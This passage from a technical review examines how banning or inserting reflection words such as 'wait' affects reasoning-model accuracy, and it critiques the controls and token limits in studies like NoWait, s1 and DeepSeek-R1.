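The losses are larger outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 63.1%, which the paper calls a slight decrease. Two models that reason about images lost 0.1 to 7.3 points of accuracy on each of the four image benchmarks, while their traces became 21% to 60% shorter. The abstract's claim that NoWait works "without compromising model utility" is therefore too strong.

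The reasoning itself matters. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt telling QwQ-32B that its thinking was already finished, the model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 40.0%. Under NoWait, it scored 68.0%.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding and colleagues penalised eight expressions (wait, hmm, hold on, alternatively, maybe, however, but and okay) heavily enough to stop the model from writing them. They tested DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-1.5B at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, accuracy stayed similar at all five difficulty levels, and responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter.

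With the penalty, accuracy fell on four of six mathematics benchmarks and rose on two, never by more than 1.8 points. On MATH-500 it fell from 79.2% to 77.7%. Ding and colleagues report an overall gain of 0.1 points, from 43.9 to 44.0, but the six scores they print average 41.5 without the penalty and 40.9 with it. This loss is small given that the traces were about a third shorter.

### Repeated "wait"

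Ding and colleagues think bans save so many tokens because models get stuck in loops of checking. The 6,023 responses they examined from the 1.5B model contained an average of 106 thinking tokens, 37% of which were "wait". Wrong responses contained twice as many thinking tokens as correct ones. Harder problems may explain both this difference and the similar pattern that Hwang and colleagues found.

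Their average probability of 0.88 for "wait" comes from the 100 responses with the most "waits", which are the most likely to contain loops, so the figure is weak evidence about a typical "wait". It is also based on only 492 "waits", although an average response should contain about 39 and the top 100 should therefore contain several thousand. Ding and colleagues call the high probability overconfidence, but a model that almost always writes "wait" at a given point may have no estimate of whether re-checking will help.

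They also inserted a single "wait" into 100 responses that contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold, though it could still be low after such an increase, for example if it rose from 0.001% to 0.1%. If one "wait" generally makes the next more likely, banning the first also prevents some of the later ones and the re-checks they would have introduced.

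### Different words, different controls

"Wait", "Hmm", "But" and "Maybe" are on all three teams' lists. Only Qian and colleagues include general connectives such as "So", "Let" and "Then". But they compiled their list of fifteen words for a different experiment, and the ban may have used the unfiltered peak tokens instead, which also include "The" and "and". In either case, much of the lost accuracy could come from banning words unrelated to doubt.

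This is conjecture, because none of the three teams compared banning "So", "Let" and "Then" with banning "Wait" and "Hmm". The later experiment by Yu and colleagues offers some evidence against it. They banned a list of 35 entries, some of them duplicates, that included "I", "we", "Let", "Using" and "Assume" as well as "Wait" and "Hmm". The distilled Qwen-7B model still did about as well, so a model can evidently manage without some very common words. But it could still use "So", "Then" and "If".

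The random control used by Qian and colleagues is a bigger problem. A model's vocabulary typically contains more than 100,000 tokens, including pieces of code and words from many languages. Suppose it has 150,000, of which 3,000 ever appear in the traces. If the researchers ban 15 at random, the expected number that the model would have used is

$$15 \times \frac{3{,}000}{150{,}000} = 0.3$$

Banning equal numbers of reflection tokens and random tokens is not enough for a fair comparison, because "So" may appear dozens of times in a trace and a random token never. If the random tokens come from the whole vocabulary, most of the bans on them would have no effect. Qian and colleagues don't say whether they drew their control tokens from the whole vocabulary or from words the model wrote, so we can't tell how far this problem affects their results.

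Yu and colleagues used two better controls. One was a list of ordinary words such as "first", "value", "total" and "result". The other was a list of words chosen to match how often the reflection markers occur. They tested two distilled Qwen models at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and averaged five runs. The benchmarks included BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The accuracy of the 7B model was:

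| Banned words | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| Reflection markers | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| Equally frequent words | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |

Here the model did better when the reflection markers were suppressed than when either set of control words was, the reverse of what Qian and colleagues found. The result of such a comparison evidently depends heavily on the choice of control words.

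Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is specific to reflection markers is only partly right, because banning equally frequent words also improved the scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro by about a point each. Their control words also rarely open a sentence, whereas "Wait" and "Let" usually do, so the two bans intervene at different kinds of position.

The smaller 1.5B model also did better with the markers banned than with either set of control words banned. But compared with no ban, banning the markers lowered its accuracy on mathematics, from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME 2024 and from 78.6% to 75.6% on GSM8K.

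### Ways around a ban

A model can keep reflecting after a reflection word is banned. Qian and colleagues noticed that when they banned "Wait", models sometimes wrote "But wait", evidently because the ban covered only the capitalised token. They suggest that such substitutes explain why accuracy sometimes rose as they banned more tokens, and they take these fluctuations in accuracy as further evidence that thinking tokens are critical. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that does as well with "But wait" as with "Wait" doesn't need the token "Wait", though it may need to re-check its work.

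NoWait suppresses every spelling of the words on its list, but models can express the same meaning in other ways. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model describing a video of a pendulum in English replaces three ordinary words on the list with little trouble, using Chinese for "any" and "another" and Spanish for "other".

The same example shows a drawback of banning so many common words. Without the ban, the model considers whether a pendulum's energy is conserved and chooses "keep same". Under the ban, it describes the video, mentions the energy and the answer options only in passing, and then gives the same answer. This second trace contains no argument for the answer, though Wang and colleagues present it as more direct reasoning.

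Yu and colleagues tested more systematically whether reflection survives a ban. They had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge whether each response verified or reconsidered anything. On GSM8K, almost all of the 7B model's reflective responses remained reflective under the ban. In one, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer.

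Instructing the models to avoid the words reduced reflection in the 7B model's GSM8K responses much more than banning the tokens did. On MMLU-Pro, however, the instruction sometimes made "wait" more frequent. The frequency of the word and the amount of reflection can therefore change separately, and in opposite directions.

We know from these examples that models replace the banned words with others, but not how much accuracy this preserves. None of the studies also banned the substitutes. A small loss of accuracy under NoWait could therefore mean either that re-checking is mostly useless, or that it is useful and the model did it in other words.

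### How a token limit can hide a loss

Shorter traces can also raise accuracy simply by fitting within the token limit. Suppose a model needs 9,000 tokens to solve a problem but has a limit of 8,192, so it gets no credit. If banning reflection tokens cuts the trace to 7,000 tokens and the answer is still right, the score goes up even though the model's reasoning hasn't improved.

The limit of 8,192 tokens clearly constrained Ding and colleagues' model. Its responses to AIME 2024 averaged 7,410 tokens without the penalty, so a large share must have come close to the limit or reached it. The penalty reduced the share of failures the researchers attribute to excessive reflection or truncation from 86% to 37%.

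Accuracy didn't rise, however, so other kinds of failure must have become more common. If those percentages apply to MATH-500, where the failure rates were 20.8% and 22.3%, these other failures rose from about 3% of problems to 14%. The penalty seems to have turned many unfinished responses into finished but wrong ones. If the limit had been higher, some of the unfinished responses might have ended correctly, and the penalty would have looked worse.

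One model appears in two of the studies with very different limits. These are the scores of the distilled Qwen-7B on AIME 2024:

| Study | Token limit | Accuracy without a ban | Accuracy with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 4,096 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 32,768 | 34.7% | 26.7% |

The ban seems to help under the tight limit and hurt under the generous one. Most of the difference is in the scores without a ban, as expected if the unrestricted model needs room to finish. But the two teams used different word lists and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

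The token limit can't explain every result. The 1.5B model tested by Yu and colleagues lost 5 points on AIME 2024 with a limit of only 4,096 tokens, where shorter traces should have been especially helpful.

A tight limit may also affect another of their arguments. They report pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 samples is correct. For the 7B model on AIME 2024, it rose from 48.1% to 58.8% under the ban. They infer that models can still find correct solutions without the markers, perhaps more easily. This is reasonable, but part of the rise may simply be due to more samples reaching an answer before the limit. None of these teams tested different limits with and without a ban, so the limit's effect remains conjecture.

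### Distilled and RL-trained models

Wang and colleagues did test whether the way developers trained a model changes its response to a ban. On AIME 2025, NoWait cost the RL-trained Qwen3-32B about 2 points. The losses for smaller, distilled models were much larger:

| Distilled model | Normal | NoWait | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0% | 61.3% | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 60.0% | 14.6 |
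| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 56.7% | 13.3 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.7% | 33.3% | 11.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.0% | 31.3% | 8.7 |

They suggest that a distilled model depends on the structure of the traces it learned from, so removing these words disrupts its reasoning. On the easier AMC 2023 problems, the same models lost at most 3 points, and two gained. Such a pattern would help reconcile the studies because five of the six models in which Qian and colleagues found peaks were distilled.

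But the models differ in size as well as training. The only RL-trained model in the Qwen3 comparison has 32 billion parameters, and the distilled ones have 14 billion or fewer. A larger model may have more ways to phrase the same thing. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would make a better comparison with QwQ-32B, but Wang and colleagues didn't include it.

The Qwen3 scores without the ban are also surprising, because all three distilled models scored higher than Qwen3-32B, which got 66.7%. With the ban, the four models rank by size, as expected. The large losses may therefore be partly due to unusually high scores without the ban. Another result in the same data looks like an error. NoWait reportedly raised Qwen3-4B's score on GPQA-Diamond from 53.5% to 76.3%, well above the 32B model's.

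The R1-Distill-Qwen-7B result is more convincing because the model also lost about 8 points on both AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. Wang and colleagues therefore agree with Qian and colleagues more than their title suggests, at least about distilled models on hard problems. Ding and colleagues found only small losses in a distilled model, but their token limit may have hidden larger ones.

Later work often treats a blanket ban as too crude. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) warns that NoWait can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. It instead keeps "Wait" and similar expressions and uses them as cues to check whether the model already has enough to answer.

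### Suppressing states instead of words

Researchers can also intervene in the hidden states, which comes closer to suppressing reflection itself. *ReflCtrl* (2025) steers these states away from a direction associated with reflection. In the distilled Qwen-1.5B and 7B models on GSM8K, this cut the text in reflection steps by 75% to 85% and other reasoning by 34% to 44%. Reflection's share of the reasoning fell from 33–40% to about 15%.

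The method therefore affects reflection more than other reasoning, but it removes a good deal of both. The count also identifies reflection steps by keywords, so a model that stopped writing "wait" but kept checking its sums would seem to reflect less.

In a harsher intervention, Zhang and colleagues multiplied any state whose norm exceeded a threshold by 0.1 in the last quarter of Qwen3-14B's layers. As a control, they shrank the same proportion of randomly chosen states by the same factor. Accuracy dropped severely when they targeted high-norm states, even when they shrank only a small proportion. The random control reduced accuracy much less, though they describe its effect as "fine" in their conference slides.

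They take this as strong causal evidence that reasoning is concentrated in high-norm states. But the targeted states lose more than the control states because their norms were larger to begin with. Shrinking a state of norm 100 to a tenth removes 90 units, while doing the same to a state of norm 50 removes 45. A fairer control would shrink other states by the same absolute amount, as far as their norms allow.

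Even with a better control, this experiment would measure the effect of shrinking states, not of suppressing words. Shrinking a state damages everything the model encodes there, including grammar and the numbers it is working with. High-norm positions also overlap only partly with reflection tokens, so accuracy could collapse even if "wait" were useless.

### What a decisive experiment would control

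A better test would start by matching the strength of the bans. Yu and colleagues matched word frequency, which is a good first step, but the formula for a ban suggests that summing the banned probability *B* over the whole trace would be more exact. A control ban with the same total as the ban on "Wait" would interfere with the model's choices to about the same extent. The control words should also open sentences as often as reflection tokens do, and general connectives such as "So" and "Then" should form a separate group.

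The experiment would then have to separate the word from the re-check. One way is to stop each trace just before "Wait" and continue it in four ways, with or without the word and with or without a re-check:

| | Re-check | No re-check |
|---|---|---|
| **With "Wait"** | "Wait, 3 × 24 is 72, not 62." | "Wait, so she has 45 left." |
| **Without "Wait"** | "3 × 24 is 72, not 62." | "So she has 45 left." |

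Researchers would need to apply such edits to many traces and let the model finish each one. They would also need to include re-checks that find nothing, since supplying only successful corrections would reveal the answer. If accuracy depended on the re-check but not on the word, banning "Wait" would affect accuracy only when it also stopped the model from checking. If the word had an effect of its own, banning it would change accuracy even if the model did the same re-check.

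When reflection tokens are banned during ordinary generation, a judge should count re-checks after all the opening words are removed, so that "Wait" can't influence the label. Researchers should also look for substitutes in other spellings, phrases and languages. Banning these substitutes one after another would show whether accuracy falls only once the model has run out of ways to express doubt.

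Every comparison should use several token limits, including one high enough that almost all traces finish, and report the share of unfinished traces alongside accuracy. Comparing distilled and RL-trained models of the same size, ideally from the same base model, would show whether the training method changes the effect of suppression. AIME alone has too few problems to reliably detect the effects in dispute, which are often only a few points.

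Every ban described here applies throughout the trace, whether or not a particular "Wait" falls at an information peak. To test whether the peaks matter, researchers could ban the word only at peaks in some runs and only elsewhere in others, with the same total *B*. If "Wait" matters because of the information in the state before it, banning it at the peaks should do more harm.

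## What happens when reflection tokens are added

Inserting "Wait" can help a model even if the model can do without the word. A model that can't write "Wait" may re-check its work in other words, as Yu and colleagues saw, so banning the word does little harm. But the same model may stop too early on some problems, and an inserted "Wait" could make it re-check those. Alternatively, "Wait" may help where the model writes it unprompted, for instance after a wrong sum, but not after a finished answer, where researchers usually insert it.

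### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known method, budget forcing, in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, then used budget forcing to control the length of the new model's traces. To shorten a trace, they insert the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer. To lengthen one, they block that marker when the model would generate it and append "Wait" instead.

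In one example, a model counts the r's in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

With budget forcing, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. Accuracy leveled off by the sixth extension, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often can make the model repeat itself.

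Scores also rose on MATH-500 (92.6% to 93.0%) and GPQA-Diamond (56.6% to 59.6%), partly because of a cap of about 30,000 tokens, which makes a model that is stuck in a loop give its best guess. With the cap and no "Wait", the model scored 93.0% and 57.6%, so adding "Wait" made no difference to the MATH-500 score and raised the GPQA-Diamond score by four problems out of 198.

### "Wait" against other strings

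Muennighoff and colleagues also blocked the end marker twice and compared what happened when they appended different strings, or none:

| Extension | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Two, nothing appended | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Two, "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Two, "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Two, "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

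"s1: Simple test-time scaling" concludes that "Wait" generally works best, but it beats "Hmm" by only one AIME problem and ties with it on the other two benchmarks. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of −13 to +20 points for another one-problem difference on AIME, between two sets of training data.

The difference between a cue and no cue is clearer. Adding "Wait" led to 14 more correct answers on MATH-500 than plain continuation, and 9 more on GPQA-Diamond. Much of this gap arises because plain continuation did worse than stopping. But all three strings express doubt or a change of approach, so we can't tell whether "So" or "Next" would have worked as well.

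A larger comparison also found little difference between reflection words. *Believe Your Model* (2026) describes a method that inserts a word where the model's confidence drops sharply. With 64 traces per question on five benchmarks, average accuracy was between 66.8% and 67.1% for "wait", "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The largest gap on any one benchmark was 2.6 points, between "wait" and "Wait" on AIME 2024. Since those two differ only in capitalization, smaller gaps between different words are little evidence that one works better than another.

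### How often the answer changes

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) separated the effects of shortening and lengthening reasoning in budget forcing. Most of the rising curve in *s1* comes from shortening, because a model that has to answer after 500 tokens does worse than one allowed 8,000. Wu found the same pattern in models that had never trained on long reasoning traces.

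The effects of appending "Wait" were much less regular. The *s1* model's accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. It solved one problem after one "Wait", but after a second it got that problem wrong and solved a different one.

Wu also ran other models several times on AIME 2024 at a temperature of 0.7. The distilled Qwen-32B stayed at 77.8% accuracy after one "Wait" and after two. It kept its previous answer about 98% of the time, and after the second "Wait" it repeated its previous response word for word more than half the time. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had no training on long reasoning traces, gained the most. It went from 15.6% to 18.9%, or three more correct answers out of 90.

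Wu appended "Wait" to the model's output and sent back the whole conversation, whereas in budget forcing, Muennighoff and colleagues intervened before the model had left its reasoning. A model that can see its finished answer may be more inclined to repeat it.

### Appending a thinking token

Qian and colleagues adapted budget forcing to their own list of words. Their method, Thinking Token based Test-time Scaling (TTTS), lets the model finish its initial output. If some of the token budget remains, TTTS appends one of the fifteen thinking tokens and the model continues from there.

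In tests of the distilled Llama-8B model under a range of token budgets, TTTS beat ordinary generation on GSM8K and MATH-500, and on GSM8K it kept improving after ordinary generation had levelled off. On AIME 2024 it was slightly worse at some intermediate budgets and did better only above 6,144 tokens. Because TTTS acts only after the model has finished, the lower scores suggest that the model abandoned some correct answers or didn't get back to them before the budget ran out.

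The two conditions have the same token limit but don't use the same number of tokens. A model that finishes after 800 tokens leaves most of a 2,048-token limit unused, and TTTS uses the rest. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the particular words TTTS adds. Qian and colleagues don't compare their thinking tokens with other words or with plain continuation, and many of those tokens don't express reflection.

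### Passing a state through the same layer twice

Their second method, representation recycling, adds no words. When it is triggered, one chosen layer ℓ* applies its usual computation, TF, a second time, to its own output *h*:

$$h'_{\ell^*} = \mathrm{TF}_{\ell^*}(h_{\ell^*})$$

The remaining layers then process the new state as usual. The idea is that a state containing a lot of information about the answer is worth processing further.

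Qian and colleagues report gains for the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B models on all three of their math benchmarks. The largest gain they cite is a 20% relative improvement for Llama-8B on AIME 2024. They ran the test at temperature 0 on 30 problems, so an exact 20% could mean going from 5 correct answers to 6, from 10 to 12, or from 15 to 18. Another team measured 42% accuracy for the same model without any intervention, which makes a gain of two or three problems more likely than one.

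Qian and colleagues recorded the words found at MI peaks in the MATH training set, then triggered recycling whenever the model wrote one of them. The method can't detect the peaks directly because that requires the correct answer, which is unknown when the model is solving a new problem. A "So" therefore triggers recycling whether or not it is at a peak.

The recycled state may not be the one that was measured. The peaks were measured in the last layer, but the recycled states come from a middle or high layer. The model has also moved past the peak state by the time it has written "Wait", so the method must either compute that state again or recycle the next one, which has "Wait" as its input, and the paper's description fits both.

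A direct test would use problems with known answers and compare runs that recycle states at the peaks with runs that recycle them at other uses of the same words. Qian and colleagues don't describe this control or one that recycles states at ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues reported gains from recycling states at norm peaks, so extra processing may help for reasons unrelated to MI.

### When more thinking lowers accuracy

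Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, kept adding "Wait" for much longer. They tested three distilled models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including the Llama-8B model, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. For every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy rose and then fell.

One model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. This is compatible with the steady gains from TTTS, because the TTTS tests may have stopped before the point where accuracy declines.

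Ghosal and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to greater randomness in the answers, and call the early gains largely an illusion. In their simplified model, answers are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ², the reward is a bell curve with variance 1, and *d* is the distance between the two centres. The average reward is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(1+\sigma^2)}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(1+\sigma^2)}\right)$$

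If *d* is 3, the average reward is 0.030 at a variance of 1, rises to a maximum of 0.081 at a variance of 8, and falls to 0.038 at a variance of 99. Increasing the variance raises the reward at first because more answers land near the target, then lowers it because most answers land far away.

Near misses earn no credit on school mathematics problems, though. If "Wait" merely replaced some answers with new ones at random, accuracy could rise above 82.2% only if the new answers were right more than 82.2% of the time. With "Wait", the model solved about 67 more of the 1,320 problems, so it corrected more answers than it spoiled. This is a real gain, even if the answers also became more varied.

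To support their explanation, they sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured the entropy. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0, while accuracy fell to 78.3%. These figures are hard to reconcile if the entropy covers only the answers. By the reasoning behind Fano's inequality, a model that is right 78.3% of the time would need more than 1,000 equally likely wrong answers per question to reach an entropy of 3 bits, and about 90,000 to reach 3 nats, so the measurement probably includes differences in how the model words its answer.

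The decline holds whether or not this explanation is right. It matters in practice because the same number of tokens can instead produce several independent traces for a majority vote. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, the 1.5B model lost about 12 points when it used them on repeated "Waits" and gained about 10 when it used them on separate traces. Ghosal and colleagues note that they haven't tested larger models.

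Muennighoff and colleagues wondered whether budget forcing would work better on a model trained with RL. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a negative result for one such model, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. That training had stopped the model from improving with larger budgets. The researchers discarded its final answer, removed the end marker, appended "Wait" and let it continue. The model used more tokens, but it still didn't improve with larger budgets. A model trained with a longer limit might respond differently.

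### Timing the words instead of adding more

Later methods change how likely reflection tokens are at different points in the trace, without forcing the model to continue past where it would normally stop. *CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a triangular wave to the logits of reflection tokens. The wave starts at zero, rises to *A*, falls to −*A* and returns to zero, repeating every *C* tokens.

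In the earlier example, "So", "Wait" and "But" have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which gives "Wait" a probability of 24.5%. With *A* set to 3, that probability rises to 66.5% at the top of the wave and falls to 1.8% at the bottom. The schedule depends only on the position in the trace, so it may raise the probability of "Wait" after a correct step and lower it after a mistake.

CyclicReflex nevertheless beat ordinary generation for all three distilled models on all four mathematics benchmarks, with traces of similar length. Adding "Wait" in the style of *s1* lowered accuracy in 8 of the same 12 comparisons:

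| Model, on AIME 2024 | Ordinary | "Wait" added | CyclicReflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23% | 17% | 30% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43% | 33% | 50% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42% | 43% | 53% |

These gains may be less reliable than they look. A score of 42% is impossible in a single run on 30 problems, so some of the ordinary scores must be averages over several runs. Every CyclicReflex score on AIME matches a whole number of problems, as do the average trace lengths, which suggests single runs. Fan and colleagues also find that results depend on the wave's settings, especially *C*. If they chose the settings by their scores on the same problems, the reported gains would be too high.

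Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PathCal*, tested directly whether the next word matters. They stopped traces of the distilled Qwen-7B model at many points, forced either "So" or "But", and let the model finish. Everything before the forced word was identical, which brings this close to the controlled experiment that the suppression studies lacked. They grouped the stopping points by how often the model reached the right answer without a forced word. The table gives the success rate after "So" minus the rate after "But", in percentage points:

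| Benchmark | Usually fails (25% or less) | Undecided | Usually succeeds (75% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −3.0 | +7.1 | −0.1 |
| AIME 2024 | −5.6 | +6.2 | +0.6 |
| AIME 2025 | +1.1 | −10.3 | −0.9 |

The choice of word matters most when the model is still about as likely to succeed as to fail. Some of this pattern may be noise, since estimates of a success rate are least precise near 50%. But if the effect is real, it helps explain why "Wait" does so little after a finished answer, when the outcome is usually settled.

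The PathCal method itself acts only when words that continue the current line ("So", "Therefore") compete with words that leave it ("But", "Alternatively"). If *C* and *B* are the two groups' scores, based on their next-token probabilities, the strength of the intervention is proportional to

$$g = \frac{4CB}{(C+B)^2}$$

This value is 1 when the groups are evenly matched and close to 0 when one dominates. If the second group is strong enough, PathCal raises the logits of the first group and lowers those of the second. Jiang and colleagues report equal or better accuracy on six benchmarks, usually with shorter traces.

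PathCal always pushes towards continuing the current line of reasoning, but the paper's own experiment doesn't consistently support this. At undecided points on AIME 2025, forcing "But" led to the right answer 47.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for "So". A method that could detect when the current line was wrong would sometimes have to push away from it.

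## The "aha moment" and what base models already do

All the methods so far start from a model that already writes "wait". DeepSeek claimed that this habit appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero during training, at the "aha moment". Other researchers soon reported that base models already stop and reconsider their work.

### What DeepSeek observed

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek prints part of a trace from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of this equation, where *a* is greater than 1:

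$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root and squares again to get a fourth-degree equation. A few lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here". It then writes that it will re-evaluate its work step by step, and squares both sides again.

The printed algebra is correct, and the re-evaluation starts by repeating it. DeepSeek leaves out some lines before the interruption and ends the excerpt before the model reaches an answer, so readers can't tell whether the model had made a mistake or went on to fix one. Squaring can introduce false solutions, and only one of the four roots solves the original equation, so there was a good reason to pause, but neither fact appears in the printed lines.

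The supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), also reports that ten reflective words became five to seven times as frequent during training. The overall rise was gradual, but "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Meanwhile, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

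The responses also became much longer, however. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran R1-Zero and its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH problems and measured the average response in characters:

| Responses | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 |

If the text became eight times as long and the number of reflective words grew five to seven times, R1-Zero may have used them no more densely than its base model did. This comparison is rough because the two teams probably measured different responses. It also doesn't apply to "wait", which was almost absent at first.

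Some of the sudden rise in "wait" may come from a higher limit on response length. DeepSeek doubled the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, and it reports that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. However, the model had already begun to use the word by then.

Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the growth in length is an artefact of GRPO. In the version they analyse, training divides each response's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division and another normalisation in training a small Qwen model, its wrong answers became much shorter.

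This probably didn't affect R1-Zero much. DeepSeek's published formula for R1-Zero doesn't divide by length, and wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after RL.

### A new word, a new behaviour or a new ability

The "aha moment" could mean that R1-Zero began to use a new word, to re-examine its work, or to solve problems it couldn't solve before. DeepSeek's counts support the first reading, at least for "wait". But DeepSeek makes the much stronger claim that the model autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies, which implies a new behaviour and suggests a new ability.

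Each of these changes can happen without the others. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero in which the model learned complex self-correction without the human-sounding "Wait, wait". A model could also gain ability without reflection, for example by learning to get 3 × 24 right the first time.

### Reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base

R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so that model is the obvious place to look for earlier reflection. Liu and colleagues gave it and several other base models the same 500 problems. They sampled eight responses to each problem at each of ten temperatures, for a total of 40,000 responses per model.

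They searched the responses for fifteen phrases, such as "recheck", "think again" and "go over the steps", and also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response reflected. They left "wait" off the list because it too often appeared without any reflection. Each method caught some of the other's errors. The phrase search wrongly flagged an instruction to try the next number and "check again", and GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged a response that only moved from one candidate, 496, to the next, 492.

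Liu and colleagues found "a decent amount" of self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base and more in R1-Zero. In one example, the base model interrupts a calculation with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it finds no valid solution and writes that it will verify the conditions of the problem. A third contains "Aha!", but there the model has only found a useful identity.

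These examples settle the question of existence. The model behind R1-Zero could already reconsider its work, sometimes with the word "wait". How common this was is harder to judge, because in their main comparison Liu and colleagues count a problem as reflective if any of its eight responses reflects. If each response has a 5% chance, the share of problems counted is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^8 \approx 34\%$$

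They also tested whether reflection correlates with accuracy in R1-Zero. They took the problems on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

This comparison improves on the earlier ones between right and wrong traces because it holds the problem fixed. But if reflection made no difference, we would still expect the reflecting responses to come out ahead on about half the problems, or slightly fewer because of ties. The result is therefore consistent with no effect or a small positive one. Reflection could also help more than the result shows, because a model is more likely to reflect after an attempt has gone wrong.

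### Recovering from flawed reasoning

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI tested reflection much earlier in training. It gave questions in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge to 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly documented family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Each question came with a flawed solution ending in "Wait,".

In one version, which Essential AI calls situational reflection, the flawed solution came from another source, usually a larger model that had inserted small errors into correct reasoning. In the other, self-reflection, it was the checkpoint's own wrong attempt. Each version covered 240 combinations of six datasets and 40 checkpoints. Models recovered at least once in 231 combinations for situational reflection and 154 for self-reflection.

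"At least once" is a very lenient standard. One recovery among the 9,070 items in the situational GSM8K set would count as a success for the whole combination. The self-reflection sets are smaller, with 41 to 988 questions, and harder, because Essential AI kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly. The totals of 231 and 154 therefore make the models look more capable than they are, and the gap between the totals may partly reflect the choice of questions.

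The trends are better evidence. Essential AI correlated several measures with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining:

| Correlation with pretraining compute | Others' errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model explicitly reflects | 0.49 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| How often it answers correctly | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.69 |

As pretraining continues, models acknowledge errors more often, including their own. They also get better at recovering from errors that someone else made, but improve much less steadily at fixing their own. On GSM8K, the amount of pretraining had a correlation of 0.75 with acknowledging their own errors and 0.26 with fixing them.

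Essential AI then varied the ending of the flawed solution on GSM8K-Platinum, a revised version of GSM8K. Some solutions had no added ending, some ended in "Wait," and some in "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without an ending, models recovered more often as pretraining continued. Accuracy with "Wait," was higher and followed a simple formula:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e) \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

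Here *e* is the share of responses to "Wait," that explicitly acknowledge an error, acc_mistake is the accuracy after the full admission, and acc_none is the accuracy of implicit reflection with no ending. If a model acknowledges the error half the time and the two accuracies are 60% and 20%, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40%.

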